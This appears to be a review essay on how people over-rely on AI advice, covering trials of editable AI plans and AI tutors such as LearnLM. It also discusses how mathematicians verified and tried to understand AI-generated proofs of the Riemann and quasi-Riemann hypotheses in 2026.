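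Only a plain reminder to verify the information significantly improved it on the logic questions, and the reminder did not help with the estimates. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites this experiment as evidence that adding friction can change how much people rely on an AI without making them better judges of its advice.

Letting people decide when to ask for advice has a similar weakness. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They were more likely to follow advice they had asked for than advice that appeared automatically, whether or not it was correct. People probably asked when they were unsure, which is also when they were least able to spot a mistake. Overall performance did not improve. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI advice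 when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

Partial solutions can help a learner but may be worse for someone checking an answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This makes sense for the path task, because a complete path is easier to check, as in the maze experiments. A system that leaves out steps to make people think may also remove information they need to catch its errors.

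*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that even when a system makes people think first, its explanation usually covers only its own recommendation. A doctor who suspects a different diagnosis gets no help weighing it. The paper proposes helping people compare several possibilities, so that they can test their own idea as well as the system's.

### Asking questions about an AI's plan

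Many AI tools now show a plan before they start work, so people can catch a misunderstanding early. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would make people review it more carefully. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and draft from an AI, and planted errors in three of the five. Before judging the work, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

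Participants who were asked about assumptions over-relied on the AI least, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this question worked best. However, its only significant advantage was over the "what if" question (*p* = 0.008), and it was not significantly better than asking no questions. Participants rated both questions together as the most helpful, although the combination did not significantly improve their judgments.

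The paper also contains a contradiction. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had 0.45 times the control group's odds of an accurate judgment (*p* = 0.002), although its unadjusted accuracy was the highest of the four groups. The model reverses the order of all four groups and the finding that people did worse on tasks with errors. The most likely explanation is that the researchers accidentally modeled the odds of an inaccurate judgment. If so, asking about assumptions roughly halved the odds of a mistake compared with asking nothing, which would be much better evidence for their conclusion. They would need to check the coding before anyone could rely on either interpretation.

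### Letting people edit the steps

Someone who can change a step has more control than someone who can only accept or reject the result. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tools that let people change steps and compares them with an ordinary chat assistant. Eighteen people used all three to answer questions about datasets, such as which Nivea products had the highest ratings. The AI's first attempts had flaws, such as leaving out some of Nivea's sub-brands.

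One tool worked through the analysis a step at a time, showing its assumptions and code for each step. The other divided the work into three phases: assumptions about the data, a plan, and the code. People could edit the assumptions, plan and code in these tools, whereas with the chat assistant they could only send more messages.

| | Chat | Step by step | Three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed (of 36) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
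| Times people said they had finished but had missed a problem | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |

People felt significantly more in control with both editable tools and said the work was easier to check and correct. The tools did not significantly reduce the number of missed problems or change the time taken. With only 18 people in the study, however, a real reduction in missed problems could easily have gone undetected.

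Participants' comments suggest why editing may not help more. Some wanted to see a result before deciding what to change. Others avoided changing an early step because the system would regenerate everything after it and discard their later edits. One participant worried about having to "read everything every time" after a small change. The three-phase tool showed so much information that people felt significantly more overwhelmed than with the chat assistant.

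He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, describe a design that could prevent some of this lost work. Their system, AMBIPOM, draws a plan as a graph in which each node is a task for an AI agent and each link shows what information passes between tasks. The user can select part of the graph and ask for changes to that part alone. If *P* is the whole plan and *S* the selected part, the new plan is

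*P*′ = planner(*S*, feedback) ⊕ (*P* \ *S*),

which means that the AI rewrites *S* and then reconnects it to everything it left alone. The AI sees only the selected part and its inputs and outputs, not the full plan or conversation. This helps it keep to the required format, but it could miss a reason for the original design that lies elsewhere in the plan. He and colleagues tested the system with 13 people from an industry research laboratory and describe trade-offs between effort, control and risk.

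In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model's reasoning. Their program, Hippo, turns the model's chain of thought into a tree of topics. It pauses when it needs the user's opinion, and the user can add, edit or delete branches before reading the answer. Sixteen people used it for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents with cognitive decline. They also used a version that showed the reasoning as ordinary editable text. The table gives their average ratings out of 7.

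| | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Could easily control the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Confident about the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Cautious when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 |

The first three differences were significant, but the last two were not. Seven people said Hippo made them more cautious, and seven said it made them less cautious. One of the less cautious people said that working with the reasoning made it easier to trust that the answer would reflect their feedback. That trust may be reasonable for a personal dilemma, but it could make someone less likely to check a factual answer.

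People rarely edited Hippo's tree unless the program stopped to ask them something. One participant using the plain text said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." An edit button evidently gives people little control if they can't tell which steps need their attention. A well-chosen question can direct them to a step that depends on something only they know.

Newer tools build such questions into the planning stage. *Magentic-UI* (2025) argues that time spent on a shared plan should save time later by resolving ambiguities and letting people contribute what they know. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a version for spreadsheets, based on the "plan modes" already common in programming tools. The agent asks questions, then proposes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The user can edit the plan and run only part of it.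 Someone making a household budget could delete a category for debt payments, run the first four steps and look at the spreadsheet before continuing.

Kumar and colleagues had 24 people use an agent with and without this plan mode. With it, people steered the agent more by answering questions at the start and less by asking for corrections afterwards. They preferred working that way, but their finished spreadsheets were not notably different. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added a plan mode to Excel Copilot.

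*Vis-CoT* (2025) reports a much larger benefit. Users could remove faulty steps from a model's reasoning and add their own, which raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over systems without this interaction. But the tests included grade-school mathematics, where a person might know the answer without the model's help. A comparison with people working alone would show how much of the gain came from the collaboration.

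In these small studies, editable steps fairly consistently made people feel more in control, but there was little evidence that they improved results. Feeling in control may still matter for a budget or a personal decision, because the user is the best judge of what they want. When an analysis has a right answer, feeling in control doesn't make an unnoticed error any less harmful.

### Trials of AI tutors

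Tutors can adjust their help to the learner, so they come closer to the fading that teachers recommend. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in which Google and the education company Eedi tested an AI tutor with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. When a student got the first question in a mathematics unit wrong, they received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching.

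A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could change or replace it before the student saw it. The model had the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The tutors approved 74.4 percent of its messages unchanged, and a later review found factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages the model drafted.

| | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
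|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Eventually correct on that question or a similar one | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row measures learning best, because students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. Both kinds of tutoring raised scores much more on the original question than on the one from the next unit. A student who has just discussed a multiple-choice question may know which option to pick without being able to use the idea elsewhere.

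Students did better on the next unit after supervised LearnLM chats than after hints, and the researchers put the probability of a real advantage above 99.9 percent. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, with a 95 percent credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The trial supports using LearnLM to help human tutors, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody checked the messages. The next unit was a short-term test, so the advantage may not have lasted.

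Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a more demanding alternative, a university physics class that used active learning, where students work on problems in class instead of listening to a lecture. According to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students assigned to the AI tutor learned more in less time and felt more engaged. The course's instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to use, so the study did not test whether a chatbot could plan and teach a physics lesson by itself.

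Results from surgical training are less favorable. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combines trials in which trainees practiced simulated operations with feedback from an AI or a human expert. The two groups did equally well on one measure of skill. The AI group scored slightly higher on the other, but nearly 80 percent of the weight in that comparison came from one trial with serious flaws. Trainees also found the AI's teaching more distracting. Feedback on physical movements is quite different from explaining algebra, so these trials provide little evidence about chat tutors.

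In the school and university trials, as in the Turkish one, people prepared the material, checked the messages, or both. Someone learning from an AI at home usually has no such help, and it would be hard to provide for a problem that no teacher can solve.

### When the user just wants the answer

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all introduced study modes, which guide students with questions instead of giving a full solution immediately. The LearnLM trial is encouraging for this approach, but it did not test these products as students use them. Students use them without a supervisor, and those who get tired of the questions can switch to ordinary chat and ask for the answer.

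The LearnLM trial also shows how withholding can go wrong. When tutors changed LearnLM's messages, their most common reason (44.3 percent of edits) was to adjust the pace so that students did not become exasperated. LearnLM sometimes kept asking for explanations after a student had solved the problem. One tutor described a typical reaction: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Self-explanation can help people learn, but a student who already understands a step may gain nothing from another question about it.

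Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec discourages emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a separate problem from losing a skill.

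Anthropic's standard allows for people's different goals, but it can be hard to apply because people may not know what they lose by relying on AI. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so they might well have endorsed their use of it. There would have been good reason to override their wishes for the sake of their learning, but the same policy would frustrate a professional who needs a formula before a meeting and has no interest in learning it.

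It might be better to let people decide before they start what kind of help they will get. A student could turn off full solutions for an evening's homework, before they are tempted to give up on a problem, and still be able to see the answer after a serious attempt. Trying a short problem without help at the end would show them whether this was working.

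## What happens when a proof is correct but too hard to follow?

The AI tutors in the school and university trials taught material that teachers already understood. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that nobody had been able to prove, and leading mathematicians were the ones learning. They could sometimes find out within a day that a proof was correct, but understanding why it worked took much longer.

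### How a computer certifies a proof

Some of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes a theorem and its proof as code. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result.

Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "*n* is even" means that *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The proof starts with *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, then shows that *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), first by substitution and then by the distributive law. The proof assistant's kernel, the program that checks the proof, compares each step with the rule supposed to justify it. This requires no understanding of what evenness is for, and the kernel can check a proof with millions of steps in the same way, even if no person could follow the whole argument.

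*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a formal check establishes only that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms. People still have to decide whether the statement means what the original theorem meant, and whether the result is new. An AI that translates a theorem into Lean can accidentally change its meaning and then prove the changed version. Somebody therefore has to understand the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

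On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users and developers certified that it was correct. They had ruled out four possible problems:

| Possible problem | How they ruled it out |
|---|---|
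| Lean's version of the hypothesis is wrong | Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| The code does not run properly | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves something else | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The checking program is faulty | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted the proof |

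Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran this check with an AI tool, but published the scripts so that anyone could repeat it.

### A proof that number theorists could unpack

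The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. A zero with real part β can make the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* wrong by roughly *x*^β. Under the hypothesis, no zero has a real part greater than 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that all the real parts are below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 7/8, the estimate for primes below 10²⁴ could be off by about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full hypothesis. Before October 2026, nobody had proved any such limit.

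On 6 October, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof came in two papers, one with a limit of 7/8 and the other with a weaker limit of 11/12. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

Two of those experts, Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, had an advantage because the proof relied partly on techniques they had pioneered to study cubic Gauss sums. These are sums of complex numbers that depend on which remainders are perfect cubes in modular (clock) arithmetic. Most of the other ingredients were older. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces one of them, the cubic theta function, to work by Kubota in 1969 and Patterson in 1977. The function's symmetries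 give an equation for certain sums, and Patterson's formulas for its coefficients connect those sums to cubic Gauss sums.

Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but Dunn called this one "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Radziwiłł could recognize its parts and concentrate on how they fitted together, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to guess at ideas that had no names.

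According to Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn believed on 23 October that the paper with the 11/12 limit was correct. But he and other mathematicians were still reviewing it to learn why the arguments worked and how far the method could go.

Other papers soon built on the proof. The first to improve its limit is dated 12 October, six days after the announcement. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites at least five follow-up papers from that month.

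In *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, Ji (2026) set out to write a shorter, more readable proof. OpenAI's papers use a number system that contains the cube roots of 1. Ji moved the argument to the Gaussian integers, which contain the fourth roots of 1, and replaced cubic Gauss sums with quartic ones. The new argument gives information about the product ζ(*s*) × *L*(*s*), where ζ is the zeta function. Since *L* is always finite, the product is zero wherever ζ is zero, so if the product has no zeros in some region, ζ has none there either.

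Ji's limit is 599/600, far weaker than 7/8, but any fixed limit below 1 is enough to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. A reader who wants to know why the theorem is true may be better off reading Ji's version.

Applying a method to a new problem is normally good evidence that someone has learned it. A follow-up paper that does this is weaker evidence, because it may show what a person can do with an AI's help rather than alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose AI contributions, and that the true share is probably higher.

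### Seventeen million lines of code

Alpöge released his proof as 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with a four-page note. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the note explains some of his inspiration but does not contain the proof. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, and that posting an enormous unreadable document would be inappropriate.

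The note did not help experts much. One told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reported that the code was also hard to learn from, since only one file contained any comments. Volunteers mapped the code and found that the final argument took up only 6.6 percent of it. The rest built the tools for that argument, including a good deal of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked, so the volunteers couldn't simply delete it. Their automatic search for unused code found only about 8 percent to remove.

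On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two rewritten versions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines and comes with documentation and a guide to the files. Like the translator models for school mathematics, the rewriting changes the steps but keeps the conclusion. Here, though, the kernel can confirm that the new steps are valid.

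Jay estimated that the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, by scaling down from 250,000 pages for the original. This assumes that each line of the new code needs no more explanation than a line of the old, which is doubtful because Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to be as short as possible.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three parts:

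1. Take a particular weighted sum over the primes, with its expected value subtracted. Show that in certain ranges, including some that start as late as desired, it never rises above about *x* raised to a power just over 1/2.
2. Show that any zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push the sum above that limit.
3. Use a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero to the left of 1/2 with one to the right. Since there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

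For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would make the sum swing by roughly *x*^0.6, which is 10¹² when *x* is 10²⁰. If the first part of the proof limits the sum to *x*^0.509, the sum can't exceed about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ at that *x*. The two results contradict each other, so the zero cannot exist.

The guide describes the second and third parts as well understood. The difficulty is in the first, which uses several advanced theories as well as chains of about √*x* "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. A reader can therefore understand why the limit proves the Riemann hypothesis without understanding why the limit holds.

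Rubinstein's written guide has a similar gap. The first version, at 164 pages, is dated the day after Alpöge's announcement, and a 265-page version followed a day later. Rubinstein wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, in the style of classical number theory. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses, but does not fully prove any of them. The Lean code shows that the theorem is true, but a reader of the guide still has to take the hardest steps on trust.

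When *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* appeared in November, nobody had written out the argument for human readers. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which cites a result dated 29 November, followed around the end of the month. Mathematicians need time to absorb even a complete written proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne discuss the result.

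The two proofs differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most. OpenAI released papers, while Alpöge released code. The quasi-Riemann proof used techniques whose inventors were ready to read it, while the other was an enormously long argument that combined several fields. Number theorists also had more time to study the quasi-Riemann proof.

### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao (2026) had warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. His essay, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, is dated 18 August and based on a July lecture. In it, he argued that solving a problem is only the first of five stages. The last column applies these stages to the Riemann hypothesis.

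| Stage | What has to happen | Riemann hypothesis, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof | Complete |
| Verification | Others confirm that it is correct | Complete, a day after release |
| Exposition | Someone explains it clearly | Under way |
| Publication | Referees and other mathematicians digest and accept it | Just beginning |
| Canonicalization | The result enters textbooks in its best form | Still to come |

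In the past, by the time mathematicians had a proof, they had usually done much of the work of verifying it and writing it up. AI separates these stages, and Tao expects "proof indigestion" as a result. He expects AI systems to produce proofs faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than people can write them up, and readable papers faster than referees can review them. He also expects more published proofs than mathematicians can work into a finished theory.

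The evidence from the autumn fits most of this forecast. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) counts 722 preprints in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI had reportedly formalized about 42 percent of them in Lean, which leaves more than 400 for people to check another way. For the Riemann hypothesis, however, Lean almost eliminated the delay in verifying the proof, and the backlog began at the stage of explaining it.

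Tao proposes giving more credit for explaining, refereeing and organizing mathematics, and less for being first to a proof. He also suggests that authors not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By his standard, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

### Can an explanation be too smooth?

Tao finds that AI-written proofs have nearly perfect grammar and formatting but often spend too long on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new ideas. Better models may fix this. A less obvious problem, he says, is that a proof can be "too slickly written".

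Proofs written by people often show which parts the author found difficult. The signs may include an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma (a minor result used to prove a larger one) or a paragraph the author has clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls these signs "natural friction" and says they show readers where to slow down. Polishing can remove them along with the typos, making routine and difficult steps look equally easy. The reader then gets through the text comfortably without learning much.

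His evidence is his own experience. As a young mathematician he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. Readers who gave up on Bourgain might disagree. The research on worked examples also suggests that beginners benefit from clear steps, so friction may help experts more than students. A fairly simple experiment could test this by giving graduate students the same proof with or without the signs of difficulty and then asking them to adapt it to a new problem.

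An author could also deliberately restore the signs of difficulty. The online guide to the Riemann proof has a passage headed "Where the difficulty lives", which directs readers to the hard estimate. This is useful, but it doesn't explain what the AI tried first or why that attempt failed. Tao says human authors can help readers by describing false starts, while current AI tools reveal little about how they solve problems.

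In one case, OpenAI tried to provide such a record of its model's reasoning, after the model proved a theorem in full. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, by a researcher who had proved a weaker version in 2016, calls the record "interesting but opaque". The proof itself was more recognizable, because it started where the 2016 paper had stopped and added techniques that specialists in neighboring fields probably knew.

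### What referees have found

The First Proof project asks mathematicians to judge AI solutions to research problems whose answers have never appeared online. The first batch was an informal, ungraded experiment. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second, in which the organizers tested four AI systems on ten problems under controlled conditions. Expert referees assessed both correctness and exposition.

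Tao reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, meaning a solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Computing usually cost tens or hundreds of dollars per problem. The grades are good evidence that AI systems can sometimes write acceptable research proofs, but they are less informative about how reliably the systems do so. If each system submitted one solution per problem, there were 40 solutions, and as few as seven may have passed. The grades also combine correctness with exposition, so they do not show how often a correct proof was badly explained.

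Weinreich (2026) objects in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded the project and that some of the money went to research grants for referees. The concern is reasonable, but the referees' financial interest would not explain why three problems received no passing grade.

Reviewers outside First Proof have also examined AI proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) covers 18 reports and critical notes on particular chapters of OpenAI's work. Some reviewers worked through individual lemmas and constants, while others focused on the overall argument, the exposition, or whether the Lean statements matched the written ones. Three reports on one chapter were favorable about the proof but left its novelty and attribution for separate judgment. Reviewers also disclosed whether they had help from AI, since an AI-led review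 is weaker evidence that a person could follow the proof.

*Primes between 8th powers?* is much harsher about the October preprints, calling most of them "unreadable" and predicting that journals would reject them without review. This is one author's opinion, not the result of a systematic survey. The same paper reports that OpenAI had withdrawn at least three of the 722 preprints and corrected 12, or about 2 percent altogether. If most of them are unreadable, few people will have checked them for errors, so the low correction rate is weak evidence that the preprints are correct.

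### A counterexample that anyone can check

A proof can also be short and easy to check but still explain very little. The Jacobian conjecture was about polynomial maps, which take several numbers as input and produce the same number of outputs. The conjecture was that if such a map can be reversed near every point, so that nearby inputs always give different outputs, then it can be reversed everywhere, so that no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output.

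Squaring shows the difference between the two conditions. It sends both 3 and −3 to 9, so nobody can recover the input from the output. But squaring does not contradict the conjecture, because it also fails the first condition near 0, where any tiny number and its negative have the same square. A counterexample has to meet the first condition at every point and still send two different inputs to the same output.

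In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample in three dimensions, which settled the question for all higher dimensions too. Mathematicians could verify it by hand by calculating one determinant, to confirm that the map can be reversed near every point, and finding two inputs with the same output. But as Weinreich points out, it is much harder to see where the counterexample came from. Like the 19 moves that solve one scrambled cube, it is easy to check but gives no general method.

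Tao then posted what he called a "digestion" of the counterexample on his blog, to explain how someone might have arrived at it. Weinreich sees the post as an attempt to show how mathematicians can still be useful when AI makes the discoveries. However, Tao disclosed that in the post he was reporting ideas he had obtained from an AI while writing it.

Weinreich compares this to a trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of a win or two draws, but only relays their moves. The comparison is unfair if, by the time he finished, Tao could explain the ideas, test them and apply them elsewhere. Readers also benefit from a good explanation wherever it came from. But the post cannot show whether people can digest AI mathematics by themselves, because an AI did part of that work.

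### Does a proof have to be understood?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that, for most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true and could share them with other mathematicians. A proof also gave people a reason to believe the theorem without taking anybody's word for it, because a skeptical reader could, in principle, go through the argument alone.

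De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The standard defense of such proofs is that someone could in principle expand a good one into a complete formal proof, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. They think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal and ask what they want from a proof.

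This argument is more convincing about insight than about trust. A skeptic does not have to take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for the Riemann hypothesis, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check or write a new checker, as several people did. They still have to trust a computer, but people also make mistakes when they read long proofs by hand. However, rerunning the check will not teach the skeptic why the hypothesis is true.

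The certified result is still useful. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin with the words "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results no longer need the "if", and people can use them without understanding Alpöge's proof. Because the result is certified, mathematicians who try to understand the proof also know that they will not find a fatal error in it.

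A related dispute is whether Alpöge should have released the proof at all. The mathematician Brian Conrad told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, replies that producing a proof once required its author to understand it, but no longer does. Persiflage compares Alpöge to someone who found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf, so everyone can now try to read it. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that this comparison gives Alpöge too little credit for his part in the discovery.

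Another reader of the post pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups although nobody understands the whole proof. That precedent is useful but imperfect, because the people who wrote that proof understood the parts they wrote. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, it may have had parts that no person had ever understood.

AI can help people understand such proofs. *On the OpenAI proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist* (2026) started from Claude's expanded draft of another OpenAI proof. Its author then worked through every line and took full responsibility for the result. In an earlier case, a proof by Claude raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros proven to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic says two of its mathematicians studied and validated the proof and produced a concise note for experts.

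Weinreich doubts that reading can replace writing, since mathematicians usually understand papers they wrote better than papers they only refereed. This is plausible, and it resembles the finding that students who copied solutions learned less than those who worked them out. But the Landau-Siegel paper's author did far more than copy, and people have always learned most of their mathematics from other people's proofs.

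It would help to know how well people understand the AI proofs they present. Hexagon, a new preprint server, requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand, but these self-reports may be unreliable, given that the Turkish students misjudged their own learning. Tao's expert-level talk would be a better test, especially if the audience asked what would happen if one of the assumptions changed and the speaker had to answer without the AI.
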